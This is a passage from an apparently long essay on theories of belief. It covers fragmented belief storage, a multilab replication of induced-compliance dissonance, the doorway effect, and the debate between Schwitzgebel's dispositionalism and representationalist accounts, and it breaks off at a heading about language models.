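Suppose you learned at Bar Bert that it closes at eight, and a friend told you at Cafe Cat that Bar Bert now closes at six. If a stranger in the street asks when Bar Bert closes, you will say "eight" without hesitation. But the next time you are in Cafe Cat and somebody mentions Bar Bert, the fragments holding the two beliefs will both be active, one because of where you are and the other because of the name. You then notice the contradiction, feel uncomfortable, and delete the weaker belief or move it to another fragment. The two fragments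 combine into one, under a principle that Bendaña and Mandelbaum call Merge.

This raises a problem for their story about the cafés. Your friend's original remark also named Bar Bert, so it should have opened BAR BERT, and you would have sorted out the closing time immediately. They could reply that being somewhere new counts for more than hearing a familiar name. But people who hear a familiar name in a new place do usually remember what they know about the person or thing named.

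Combining two whole fragments because they disagree about a closing time also seems excessive, since everything you learned in either café would then be equally available in both. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe Merge as speculative and mention a milder possibility, in which the fragments come to agree but stay separate.

Their evidence for it is that people who have changed their minds find it hard to recall their earlier attitude, and tend to think they have always held the present one. Losing the old belief would explain this, but the authors doubt that minds ever erase beliefs just because the evidence for them has gone, and renewal suggests that old associations survive a long time. They propose instead that the old belief is hard to find because a belief loses its connections to others when the mind moves it into a different fragment.

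### The belief that you are not an idiot

Bendaña and Mandelbaum conclude that, contrary to the web model, beliefs about yourself are stronger than beliefs about arithmetic. They expect that if mathematicians told you they had invented an algebra in which 2 + 2 need not be 4, you would accept this with some curiosity. But if ethicists who had been watching you closely told you that you were a very bad person, Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect you would reject this whatever evidence the ethicists produced.

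The comparison isn't quite fair. If you number the hours on a three-hour clock 0, 1 and 2, then two hours after 2 o'clock it is 1 o'clock. Learning this doesn't make people doubt how they count change at a shop, because they can accept that an unusual algebra exists without revising any belief about ordinary numbers.

On their account, self-beliefs are strong because the mind stores many copies of them, and if someone talks you out of one copy, the others remain. The thought that you are good, or that you are not stupid, can come up whatever you are doing, so your mind has stored it in many fragments, perhaps in all of them.

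But copies should protect a belief from lasting change, not from change in the moment. Bendaña and Mandelbaum use copies to explain why an implicit bias can come back after experimenters reduce it. By the same reasoning, the ethicists should find it quite easy to convince you that you are bad, and you should recover after you leave. That may be closer to what happens, since in some of the experiments Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite, researchers lowered people's self-esteem during a session. The two say only that the number of copies is part of what makes a belief strong, so something else could cause the immediate resistance.

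They also use these self-beliefs to repair Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort when their thoughts are inconsistent, and change something to relieve it. Early researchers took the inconsistency to be logical, but many standard examples don't seem to contain a logical inconsistency. A smoker who believes that smoking is bad for her, for example, isn't contradicting herself.

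One such example is effort justification. People who had to embarrass themselves to join a group, or accept stronger electric shocks, ended up liking the group more than people who got in easily. The shocks had this effect only if they were the price of joining. Bendaña and Mandelbaum imagine a recruit who goes through a long and painful initiation into the Marines and reasons, unconsciously, like this:

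1. I worked very hard to become a Marine.
2. Nobody but an idiot would work that hard without liking the Marines.
3. I am not an idiot.
4. So I like the Marines.

Suppose the recruit had believed that she didn't like the Marines. That belief and the first three lines cannot all be true, so her beliefs were logically inconsistent after all. She could fix this by giving up any of the four, but line 3 is hard to give up because it has copies everywhere, and she can hardly deny line 1, so she decides that she likes the Marines. The theory also explains why people with low self-esteem don't show the usual effect, since they don't believe line 3 and the argument fails without it.

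This is neat, but it relies heavily on line 2. Anyone free to add a premise of that kind can find a logical inconsistency in almost any behaviour. The smoker becomes inconsistent as soon as we add the premise that only an idiot would do something so bad for her. The proposal makes dissonance theory more precise only if researchers can find out independently which of these premises people believe.

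### Tuition fees in 39 laboratories

Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that the same style of reasoning occurs in all the traditional dissonance experiments. In the most common kind, induced compliance, people argue for something they oppose. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries.

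In most of the laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees. Experimenters told some students that taking part was voluntary and simply told others to begin. A third group, who also had a choice, suggested other policies for the university to look into.

Students who chose to argue for higher fees could reason as the recruit does: "I did this freely, only an idiot would do it freely without seeing some merit in the idea, and I'm not an idiot." Students who were following instructions couldn't reason this way, because they hadn't chosen freely. Porot and Mandelbaum make the same assumption when they say that people who feel forced rarely show the effect because they have nothing to rationalise. So students who had a choice should have changed their attitudes more.

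| What students did | How free they felt to decline (1 to 9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to argue for it | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for it on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Chose to write about other policies | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Having a choice made no difference. Support in the first two rows differs by 0.03 standard deviations, in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Croyle and Cooper's 1983 experiment, which Vaidis and colleagues adapted, had found an effect of 2.4 standard deviations with ten people in each group.

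Arguing for higher fees did make students somewhat less hostile to them than writing about something else. Both groups who argued for the policy also reported more discomfort and conflict than the group who wrote about something else, as dissonance theory predicts. But they may have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments. Among students who chose to argue for the policy, those who felt most uncomfortable ended up least favourable to it. This doesn't support the idea that discomfort changed people's minds, though it may only mean that the policy's fiercest opponents hated the task.

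On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, removing the premise about free choice should have had the same effect as removing the premise about not being an idiot, but it had no visible effect. They could reply that people think only an idiot would argue for higher fees, even when told to, but that would again be choosing line 2 to suit the result.

Some critics blamed the experiment. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that the instructed students rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so perhaps they felt free enough for dissonance. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied that the low-choice groups had felt even freer in nine earlier studies that researchers counted as support for the theory. They agree that they haven't disproved dissonance theory, since they tested only one kind of experiment and didn't test effort justification. But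 they worry that explaining failures after the event could make the theory impossible to refute. According to the meta-analysis *Vicarious Dissonance*, researchers still disagree about what dissonance requires, including whether it has to involve a person's view of themselves.

### Going back to the room

If places serve as headings, people should remember things better where they learned them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite a 1970 paper by Donald Thomson and Endel Tulving, but it used words as cues, so it shows that cues matter without showing that places are special. They also cite a better source, a 2001 meta-analysis by Steven Smith and Edward Vela, which found across many experiments that people remembered more in the original surroundings. The advantage shrank when people had other cues or imagined themselves back in the original place.

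The Headings Principle can explain the effect of imagination, because thinking of Bar Bert should open BAR BERT just as going there does. The effect of other cues fits the theory less well, because it suggests that place is one cue among many and is easily replaced. But Bendaña and Mandelbaum call spatial and temporal context the main thing that determines what people retrieve in several of the experiments they discuss.

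They also appeal to the "doorway effect", which Gabriel Radvansky and David Copeland reported in 2006. In a computer game, people carried objects from table to table, sometimes within a room and sometimes through a door into the next. Halfway between tables, they were tested on the object they were carrying or the one they had just put down. They recognised these objects less often if they had just gone through a door. In *Walking through doorways causes forgetting* (2011), Radvansky, Krawietz and Tamplin studied the effect on smaller screens and in a real building. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, entering the new room opens a new fragment and the old one becomes inactive.

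If so, walking back into the first room should reopen the old fragment and bring back the memory of the object, much as the dog's old response returns in renewal. But *Doorways do not always cause forgetting* (McFadyen, Nolan and colleagues, 2021) reports that people in the 2011 experiments still forgot after going back. Bendaña and Mandelbaum cite the 2011 paper but don't discuss this result. They could say that each visit to a room opens a new fragment, but then a regular at Bar Bert would have to start again with a new fragment every morning.

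McFadyen and colleagues also tried to reproduce the effect itself. In a virtual building where every room looked the same, 29 people recognised objects just as well after passing through a door as after moving the same way within a room. The researchers then made the task harder by having another 45 people count backwards as they moved. Doors still didn't stop these people from recognising the right objects. But after passing through a door, they wrongly accepted 38 per cent of descriptions that combined one object's colour with the other's shape, compared with 30 per cent when there was no door. They seem to have muddled the objects rather than lost access to them.

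In two further experiments, people memorised the positions of sixteen butterfly pictures and then walked along a corridor and back, or watched a video of the walk. Curtains across the corridor made no difference to their performance on the memory test. This is consistent with the Headings Principle, since everyone took the test back where they had started. The result from the virtual building is harder to explain, because Bendaña and Mandelbaum say that people normally open a new fragment for each new room.

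One of the researchers, Oliver Baumann, suggests an explanation that would help them. In Scimex's *Unlocking the mysteries of the 'doorway effect'*, he says that moving to a different kind of environment, rather than passing through a door, may make people forget. Taking the lift between two floors of a department store may not affect your memory, but walking out to the car park may. Headings are concepts of places, so a row of identical rooms might all fall under one heading. Another report titled *Doorways Do Not Always Cause Forgetting* (van Gemert, Chew and colleagues, 2024) describes two more virtual-reality studies, which included teleporting past the door.

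### One store or several?

Suppose you are in the park and can't remember when the warblers come. The fact may be in a fragment that you haven't opened. Or you may have a single store, and your search of it failed because nothing in the park reminded you of the right thing. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* separates these two explanations of why people can't always use what they know. Bendaña and Mandelbaum leave open which is right. Forgetting alone can't settle the question, but changing a belief might help. Imagine that you have copied the fact about May into WARBLER, and a waiter at Bar Bert then convinces you that the right month is April. If your mind had only one record and had corrected it, you would answer "April" in the park, or nothing. With two copies, you might still answer "May". That result would count against the web model. However, a single store could also keep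 the old record next to the new one and link each to the circumstances in which you learned it, as Bouton proposes for the dog and the bell. You would then say "May" in the park without having two stores.

Separate stores would be more plausible if beliefs became available in blocks, but Norby's evidence about cues suggests that they don't. If they did, anything that opened BAR BERT, for instance, would make both the warblers and the word "pusillanimous" easier to recall.

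The theory's most distinctive claim is that a mind automatically removes contradictions within a fragment but not between fragments. So if you hear two contradictory claims at the same table, you should end up not believing both, but if you hear them in different cafés, both beliefs should persist. A theory of limited search gives no special reason to expect exactly that difference.

Some existing evidence seems to count against this claim. One group of Johnson and Seifert's readers saw the report of paint in the closet and its correction in consecutive messages. By the Environmental Principle, both should have gone into the same fragment, and the readers should have dropped one. Bendaña and Mandelbaum reply that the correction may have gone into a different fragment because it didn't offer another cause for the fire, or merely because time had passed.

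As with implicit biases, that reply makes the theory very hard to test. If a new fragment can begin with the next message, the theory can explain two different answers by two fragments and two identical answers by two copies of the same belief. Bendaña and Mandelbaum even cite evidence that fragments might switch on and off within a second.

Taken literally, the principles make risky predictions. Researchers could teach people some contradictory claims in one sitting and others in separate buildings. If both kinds of contradiction survived equally often, at least one principle would be wrong. Researchers could also show the Australian fire commanders a fire and an identical back burn side by side, so that each commander noticed the conflict between their own predictions for the two. Merge implies that the commanders would then give consistent answers when they met the two kinds of fire separately.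 If they returned to their old answers a week later, that would be evidence against Merge.

### What is left of the theory

Bendaña and Mandelbaum suspect that the truth "lies somewhere between both extremes", and they don't claim to have shown that the web model is false or that theirs is true. Their suspicion seems right, partly because any one of the web model's five theses could be false while the others are true. There is good evidence that people don't consult and revise all their beliefs together, but much weaker evidence against a single store.

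In 2021, Porot and Mandelbaum described research on the structure of belief storage as being in its infancy. In a later chapter they are more confident, and say that the science of belief is now mature enough to provide concrete models of how beliefs are formed, stored and changed.

Joseph Bendaña's dissertation, *Fragmentation and Some Applications* (2024), starts from minimal fragmentation, the more cautious view that people have selective access to their information, depending on the circumstances. A mind with a single store and a limited search would count as minimally fragmented, so this view alone is not a theory of separate stores. It is much easier to defend, though, because it doesn't require anyone to tell storage from search.

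Bendaña argues that even the minimal version can explain the odd behaviour of implicit attitudes while still counting them as beliefs. Andrea Rivadulla, who cited the 2021 chapter before it came out, proposed using its model to explain delusions. A man may insist that his wife is an impostor but still have breakfast with her, which makes some philosophers doubt that he believes it. If the delusion is in one fragment and his ordinary beliefs about her are in others, he could believe it but act on it only some of the time.

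Egan lists the rationality of fragmented believers among the unsolved problems in this research, and Bendaña's dissertation states the problem more precisely. If the rules of rationality apply only within fragments, then Sydney isn't irrational when she believes there is beer while she is in the kitchen and believes there is none while she is near the shop. She wouldn't be irrational even if every one of her fragments contradicted all the others. Bendaña thinks there are compelling examples of rules that do apply across fragments, but argues that accepting them also creates a problem, because the rules could then no longer be impersonal.

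## Stored representations or patterns of dispositions, 2001 to 2026

Sydney can be irrational for holding two contradictory beliefs only if she holds both. Schwitzgebel thinks she doesn't, because she is an in-between case. In his view, once you have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she believes. He has defended this position since 2001, mainly against philosophers who think that minds literally store beliefs.

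### Matching a stereotype

Dispositions are tendencies we can describe with "if". Salt is soluble, which means it will usually dissolve if you put it in water. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) starts from clusters of dispositions that people tend to associate with one another. We expect a hot-tempered person, for example, to respond angrily to small provocations, get frustrated quickly and take a long time to cool off after a fight. Schwitzgebel calls this cluster a dispositional stereotype. He thinks that being hot-tempered is just matching that stereotype, and that believing something is likewise just matching the stereotype for that belief.

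The stereotype for believing that there is beer in your fridge includes three kinds of disposition:

- Behavioural: you look in the fridge when you want a beer, and offer one to a thirsty guest.
- Phenomenal, meaning that they concern conscious experience: you feel surprised if you open the fridge and find no beer.
- Cognitive: you conclude that there is beer in the house.

No single one of these dispositions is necessary or sufficient for the belief. A person has the belief if they have every disposition in the stereotype and lacks it if they have none. Between these extremes, the more of the dispositions a person has, especially the central ones, the more accurate it is to say they have the belief. Schwitzgebel leaves whoever is describing the person to judge how close the match has to be. Schwitzgebel (2012) extends the account to desiring, fearing, trusting someone and hating jazz in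 *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*.

Believers often don't do what the stereotype leads us to expect. Joe may know that he has beer but be too stingy to offer any, or even to admit he has it. Schwitzgebel excuses Joe because his lapse affects only a narrow range of situations. When the thirsty guest leaves, Joe will go back to thinking about his beer and drinking it. If Joe understood the question and sincerely denied having beer, we would expect him to depart from the stereotype in other ways too. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can state an exact rule for telling excuses from real departures. But he points out that it is useful to know that traffic in Los Angeles slows around five o'clock, even though nobody could list all the exceptions.

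By this test Sydney has no excuse. Every evening near the shop she says that there is no beer, and she isn't lying or confused.

### Juliet

Schwitzgebel's *In-Between Believing* (2001) argues that cases like Sydney's are common. His best-known example, from *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), is Juliet, a white professor who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent and can defend this claim well. But her everyday reactions suggest the opposite. For instance, a clever remark surprises her more when it comes from a black student than when it comes from a white student.

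Schwitzgebel calls Juliet an in-between case. He rejects three descriptions that other philosophers would give: that she judges that the races are equal without believing it, that her belief shifts back and forth, and that she believes both that the races are equal and that they aren't. In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, he argues that it is unhelpful to say that such a person believes both things. To explain what you meant, you would have to say in which respects the person acts like an egalitarian and in which they don't, and that is already the dispositional description.

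This is a good point about what we need to say in conversation. But a representationalist who says that Juliet has both beliefs is also guessing that her mind contains two representations and that different situations bring out each of them. That guess could be wrong even if the description of her behaviour is right. Schwitzgebel allows that there might be good grounds for crediting someone with contradictory representations, but he wouldn't call them beliefs. So the two sides could agree about everything in Juliet's head and still disagree about what she believes.

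Juliet's case also depends on how much weight we give to what people sincerely say. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2017) contrasts intellectualists, who think that endorsing a claim is enough or nearly enough for believing it, with pragmatists, who think that you also have to live accordingly. Schwitzgebel favors pragmatism because he thinks it directs our attention to what matters most about belief. However, a dispositionalist could be an intellectualist and make sincere agreement the main part of every stereotype, in which case Juliet would simply believe that the races are equal.

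If the pragmatists are right, people can be wrong about what they believe, and questionnaires are a poor way to find out what someone believes. A parent may sincerely agree that a child's happiness matters more than good marks and still run the household as if marks mattered more.

### What psychologists have found about belief

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum made a detailed case for representationalism in 2018. They think a theory of belief should include whatever psychologists need to explain how people acquire, store and change beliefs. In their view, that means structured representations.

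Some of their evidence suggests that the form of a thought matters as well as its subject. In a 1956 experiment, people who had to pick out spades and clubs from a pack of cards were faster and more accurate than people who had to pick out cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. Both groups were looking for the same cards, but the second group had to represent the task using "not", and so had to translate each time they saw a spade. A dispositionalist can say that this group was disposed to sort slowly, but that doesn't explain why.

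In a 2012 experiment, people read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then saw a 3 too briefly to notice it. This made them quicker to respond to an 8, but an unnoticed 8 didn't make them quicker to respond to a 3. If they had just associated the two numbers, the effect would probably have worked in both directions. They seem to have followed something like Sydney's Rule A, which adds the second half of a conditional to the belief box when the first half is already there.

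These are good reasons to think that people use sentence-like representations when they reason. But the participants had only just read the instructions or the conditional, so the experiments don't show that people store their long-standing beliefs in the same form. A pocket calculator uses symbols to work out that 7 × 6 is 42, but it doesn't have 42 stored beforehand. Representationalists can reasonably reply that a mind that reasons with sentences would probably store sentences too, though neither experiment tests this.

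Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also think representations explain some general facts about belief. You can believe that Mark Twain wrote novels without believing that Samuel Clemens did, although they were the same man. If beliefs are representations, you might have two representations of him without realising it. And you can hope or doubt anything you can believe, which makes sense if all these attitudes use the same representations. Dispositionalists can accept these facts but seem to have no comparable explanation of them.

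Much of the remaining evidence comes from social psychology. In 1959 Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith had people turn knobs for a long time and then tell other participants that the task was fun. People paid $1 to tell this lie later said they had liked the task more than people paid $20 did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the first group saw themselves as good people, realised they had lied for almost nothing, and resolved the conflict by coming to believe the task really was fun. They treat this as an example of a law about how beliefs change. That law now looks much less secure, because in the 39-laboratory experiment on tuition fees that Vaidis and colleagues published in 2024, having a choice made no difference to students' attitudes.

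They also cite experiments in which people rank twelve albums, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank all twelve again. The chosen album tends to move up and the rejected one down. This happens only in people who don't remember their first ranking, and the effect is especially large in patients with amnesia. But the rankings could shift this way even if nobody's opinion had changed. Suppose E. J. really likes one album fifth best and another eighth best but happens to rank them sixth and seventh. He will probably choose the one he likes fifth best, and his second ranking will probably be closer to his real preferences. People who remember their first ranking may simply repeat it, which patients with amnesia can't do.

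In the "sleeper effect", a claim that someone rejected because it came from a bad source becomes more convincing to them over time. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find it unclear how a disposition could get stronger without being exercised. But some dispositions do, as when a rope left in the sun becomes easier to snap. Dispositionalism still doesn't explain what changes in the person to make the claim more convincing.

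### Beliefs with no typical effects

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, revive the old objection that how a person acts on a belief depends on the rest of their mind. Socrates believed that his cup contained enough hemlock to kill him, and he drank it anyway.

Moore and Botterill think the example of beer in the fridge is misleading because people in the same culture mostly want the same things from a fridge. Someone who thought alcohol contaminated a house might react to the beer by throwing it out. Other beliefs affect what people do but have no typical effect. If you believe it is 6.30 a.m., you may jump out of bed to catch a train or go back to sleep, and on a battlefield you might do something else. Some beliefs, such as the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena, hardly ever affect what most people do. Moore and Botterill say the stereotype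 for these beliefs contains little more than a disposition to state them when you want to be informative.

This last point understates Schwitzgebel's theory, because it leaves out most of the phenomenal and cognitive dispositions. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena would be surprised to read that he died in Paris, and would distrust a guide in Corsica who pointed out his deathbed.

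The example of 6.30 is harder to answer. Schwitzgebel could include both jumping up and going back to sleep in the stereotype, each with its own condition. Moore and Botterill object that the list would be hideously complicated. That alone isn't a serious problem, since Schwitzgebel never expected anyone to finish such a list, but we still need a way to tell what belongs on it. Schwitzgebel says that even a belief nobody has considered before, such as that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard, has a stereotype. We seem to work out this stereotype by starting from the content of the belief and asking what a person with various desires would do. If so, the stereotype can't be what gives the belief its content, because we need the content to work out the stereotype. Moore and Botterill compare Schwitzgebel's approach to defining the distance between two places by how long it takes to travel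 between them by every form of transport.

This seems to be the most serious objection to stereotypes, but it isn't an argument that beliefs are stored. Davidson's interpreter also starts from the contents of beliefs and needs no view about how the mind stores them. Owens (2014) suggests another reply to the objection: when we ascribe mental states, we describe a person's dispositions as a whole. Each belief would then not need its own stereotype.

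### Which of a billion beliefs?

Schwitzgebel's chapter *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* appeared in 2026 in *The Nature of Belief*, a collection that he edited with Jonathan Lewis-Jong. An excerpt, *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, attributes four theses to "industrial-strength" representationalists:

- Presence: in standard cases, a person who believes that P has a representation with the content P.
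- Discreteness: that representation is either present in a mind (or a part of it) or absent, with few exceptions.
- Kinematics: beliefs and desires cause rational actions, and beliefs cause further beliefs, because of their specific contents or because of features of the representations that go with those contents.
- Specificity: when a person acts rationally, this is because the mind has retrieved particular representations rather than others with similar contents.

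Suppose Cynthia gets up from the sofa to fetch a beer. She believes there is beer in the fridge, that there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door, and about a billion similar things. According to Kinematics and Specificity, an exact set of these beliefs caused her to get up, whether it contained one belief, 37, or 814,406. A billion beliefs can form 2 to the power of a billion different sets. Schwitzgebel calls this the problem of causal specification. He thinks it is a pseudo-problem that shows the theory is wrong. If someone said Cynthia got up because she believed there was beer in the fridge, it would be absurd to scan her brain and reply that this was wrong because she believes there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door.

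Here Schwitzgebel assumes that Cynthia has stored all billion beliefs. A representationalist who thinks that most of them are tacit has far fewer candidates for what caused her to get up. Perhaps Cynthia has stored one sentence about beer, another about Lucky Lager, and a mental picture of the fridge door. Which of these was active is then an ordinary empirical question, though a hard one. She may also have copies in several fragments, but only the copies in active fragments could have caused her to get up. So most of the difficulty comes from the problem of tacit belief.

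A representationalist also needn't deny that Cynthia got up because she believed there was beer in the fridge. A representation of Lucky Lager in the fridge door could make that true, just as a brick landing on your foot makes it true that something heavy landed on your foot, although "a brick" is more precise. This does weaken Presence, because Cynthia might have no representation with exactly the content "there is beer in the fridge."

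Specificity is more plausible for some beliefs than for others. It made sense to ask whether Inspector Clouseau had relied on his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train, since he could easily have had one without the other. Cynthia's beliefs about her beer are so closely related that there may be no good answer to the question of which one she relied on.

Schwitzgebel also considers a representationalist who replaces the billion sentences with one detailed map of the fridge. He objects that people don't believe everything that follows from a map. Someone whose map contains a triangle may not know that its angles add up to 180 degrees. A very detailed map might also be too large for working memory, and then Cynthia would have to use part of it, and we would have to ask which part. To cover her beliefs about the ketchup, the kitchen table and the Ikea where she bought the table,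 she would also need either a great many maps or a single map of the world that was always in use.

The triangle is a problem only if having a map from which something follows is enough for believing it. A defender of maps can say that people believe only what their minds read off the map automatically, and a defender of stored sentences can give the same kind of reply about 112 and the rule for dividing by 3. It may also be enough to say roughly which part of the map Cynthia used, just as you can give a true and informative answer about which part of a room you were looking at without specifying its exact edges.

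The problem of causal specification is serious for anyone who accepts all four theses and thinks the mind stores every belief separately, but much less serious for a representationalist who allows for maps, some redundancy and a few fragments. Moore and Botterill, for example, think people have beliefs in the form of images, maps and remembered smells as well as sentences.

### Beliefs that fade

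The chapter's remaining objection, which Schwitzgebel calls the problem of indiscrete belief, concerns gradual changes and in-between cases. At college Schwitzgebel knew the last name of his roommate's best friend. Later he could have picked it out of a list but had trouble recalling it, and eventually he forgot it completely. He doesn't think there was a precise moment when he lost the belief. If Discreteness is true, he should have lost it at a precise moment, or at least over a fairly short period.

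Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that a representation can stay in the store while it becomes harder to access. Access comes in degrees, because a person may retrieve something more or less easily, and in more or fewer situations. Moore and Botterill accept this explanation of the forgotten name, but think that other in-between cases need different explanations. They think that Antonio, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but doubts it in debates, has contradictory beliefs. Ben reads in an email that a bridge on his way to work is closed, but drives towards it as usual the next morning. They think he has a conscious belief that the bridge is closed, and also a habit or an older belief that operates when he isn't paying attention.

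They explain Juliet in a similar way. She consciously believes in equality, but a different, unconscious state affects her reactions. They compare this to blindsight, in which people with brain damage say they can't see an object but can still walk around it.

Separating these cases is useful because a note on the dashboard would probably solve Ben's problem but wouldn't settle Antonio's doubts. Calling both of them in-between believers leaves out this difference. A full description of their dispositions would include it, for example by noting that Ben is disposed to turn round as soon as someone mentions the bridge.

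Moore and Botterill also say that a person can have a representation that P when there is no clear answer to whether they really believe it. Like Schwitzgebel, they deny that having a representation is the same as having a belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, by contrast, count stored representations as beliefs even when this conflicts with what we would ordinarily say. Schwitzgebel points out that, on Mandelbaum's view, if someone tells you that dogs are made of paper, you will believe it and also believe that they aren't.

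Degrees of confidence don't solve the problem. Rowbottom (2021), in *How can representationalism accommodate degrees of belief?*, argues that a theory like Fodor's can allow for them by appealing to people's dispositions to form representations. But Juliet is completely confident when she says that the races are equal, and her reactions still don't fit what she says, so it would be wrong to describe her as 70 per cent sure.

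### Does dispositionalism explain behaviour?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object more generally that a disposition can't cause anything by itself. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it. They also think dispositionalists have no good account of what does the causing. If the cause is a brain state, there is probably no single kind of brain state shared by everyone who believes there is beer in the fridge. If it is a mental representation, dispositionalism becomes representationalism. And if beliefs don't cause anything, it is hard to see how one belief could lead to another when people reason.

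Schwitzgebel accepts that something in Cynthia's mind produces her behaviour, and that it may include representations. But he sees no reason to expect these to correspond neatly to the beliefs we credit her with. He compares that expectation to thinking that every extravert must have an internal switch set to "E", because otherwise nothing would explain why they act like extraverts. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum agree that traits can help explain and predict behaviour. If you know that someone is conscientious, for instance, you can understand why they don't have credit card debt. But they deny that the trait is part of the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

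Beliefs could be useful in the same way. Saying that Sydney went to the fridge because she believed there was beer in it does more than describe her walk. It also implies that she would probably have stayed on the sofa if she had thought there was no beer, and that she will be surprised if there is none. Owens argues that statements about dispositions can even give causal explanations without referring to particular inner states. But none of this explains how Sydney's brain got her to the fridge.

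Whether beliefs are also part of that mechanism depends partly on what psychologists discover. Schwitzgebel has said he would abandon dispositionalism if they found a particular structure in people who believe, for example, that their daughter is at school. Nobody has found one, and he seems right not to assume that it exists. But the experiments with conditionals make it likely that structured representations play some part in how people reason from their beliefs.

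### Belief ascriptions as models

Tim Crane and Katalin Farkas reject both theories. Crane (2017) argues that each person has a "worldview", an overall attitude to reality that can be less specific, coherent and determinate than the beliefs we attribute to them. When we say that someone believes something, we give a simplified model of this worldview. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, add that the unconscious mind may not divide into beliefs and desires. They take it to consist of dispositions that do not correspond one to one with the beliefs we attribute. Crane and Farkas (2026), in *Lack of Attitude*, compare beliefs to character traits, which they also regard as useful idealisations.

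An underground railway map is a model in this sense. It can show the stations in the right order but get the distances wrong, and it would be a mistake to look for its coloured lines in the tunnels. If Crane and Farkas are right, it may be a similar mistake to ask whether Cynthia's belief about beer or her belief about Lucky Lager got her off the sofa. Their view resembles Dennett's theory of patterns, since both let us talk usefully about beliefs without finding a separate inner state for each one.

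Crane and Farkas think philosophers have been too quick to explain people like Juliet in terms of belief. She may choose white students for meetings after class because she prefers their company. This would be unjust, but it wouldn't require her to believe that black students are less intelligent. Similarly, tourists can be terrified on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon while fully believing it is safe.

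This explains the tourists' fear well, and probably some real discrimination, but it doesn't explain Juliet's surprise. You can prefer one person's company without being surprised when someone else says something clever. If Juliet is surprised, she must have expected something less clever, and that expectation is at least very much like a belief. Crane and Farkas acknowledge that Schwitzgebel can describe his invented character however he likes, and that their explanation is meant for real people in similar cases.

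Their view also needs a way to tell good models from bad ones. One obvious standard is how well a model predicts what people do. The model "Juliet believes that all races are equally intelligent" is good for predicting what she will say in a debate but poor for predicting her reactions in class.

### Several kinds of believing

In *The Puzzle of Belief*, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2023) suspect that nobody has managed to define belief because there are several kinds of believing. Every property that might define belief seems to be missing from some apparent beliefs. For example, many philosophers say that belief is involuntary, since you can't simply decide to believe that it is Tuesday. But ethnographers have described people who seem to choose their religious beliefs.

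They think believing must involve something more than remembering or seeing, so psychologists couldn't replace beliefs with memories and perceptions. People sometimes remember events they believe never happened, and the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure look unequal even to someone who believes they are equal. On their view, to believe an idea is to process representations of it in certain ways, wherever in the mind those representations come from, rather than to have a separate item for it in a belief box.

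Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo propose that researchers find out which properties of belief tend to occur together. They expect the resulting kinds of belief to have different functions. Most beliefs keep track of what the world is like, but others may show that someone belongs to a group or give them peace of mind.

If there are several kinds of belief, that might explain part of the disagreement between the other theories. Schwitzgebel often starts from beliefs about beer, while many of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's generalisations come from experiments in which people had to protect their view of themselves. There may be no reason to expect one theory to fit both. But anyone could then explain away a counterexample by inventing another kind of belief, so each kind has to come with predictions. For instance, if Juliet's belief in equality serves mainly to show others her values, she should express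 it more strongly in front of colleagues and rely on it less when betting on exam results.

### Juliet and the reader of the warehouse story

The table compares what the theories imply about Juliet and about someone in Johnson and Seifert's experiment who attributes toxic fumes to "burning paint" after reading that the closet was empty. Bendaña and Mandelbaum have discussed this experiment directly. For the other theories, the last column gives what they seem to imply about it.

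| Theory | Juliet | The reader who writes "burning paint" |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositionalism (Schwitzgebel) | She is an in-between case. | She believes that the closet was empty if nearly all her other dispositions fit that belief. Otherwise she is an in-between case. |
| Stored beliefs in fragments (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum; Bendaña and Mandelbaum) | She has contradictory beliefs, and uses one in planning and speech and the other in quick reactions. | She believes both the report and the correction, and the question determines which one she uses. |
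| Stored information in many formats (Moore and Botterill) | She consciously believes in equality, but an unconscious state affects her reactions. | She still has the information about the paint, but it may be unclear whether she believes it. |
| Ascriptions as models (Crane and Farkas) | Her tastes and feelings may explain her behaviour better than any belief. | "She believes the closet was empty" is a useful model for some of her answers but not others. |
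| Several kinds of believing (Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo) | It depends on what kind of believing her belief in equality involves. | Remembering the report isn't the same as believing it, so it depends on how she processes what she remembers. |

Some of these differences are about how to use the word "belief", but others lead to different predictions. If Juliet uses her egalitarian belief when she plans, she should mark essays more fairly when she takes her time than when she is in a hurry. If she only prefers the company of white students, her estimates of who is clever should be accurate even when she is in a hurry. Schwitzgebel's theory is compatible with either result.

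Researchers could also ask readers of the warehouse story to bet on whether investigators will find melted paint cans. If readers believe both the report and the correction, those who have just written "burning paint" should bet that the cans are there, and those who have just recalled the correction should bet that they aren't. But if "burning paint" was only an unchecked guess, having money at stake should make the first group think of the correction, and both groups should bet against the cans.

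## Whether language models store discrete beliefs, 2022 to 2026

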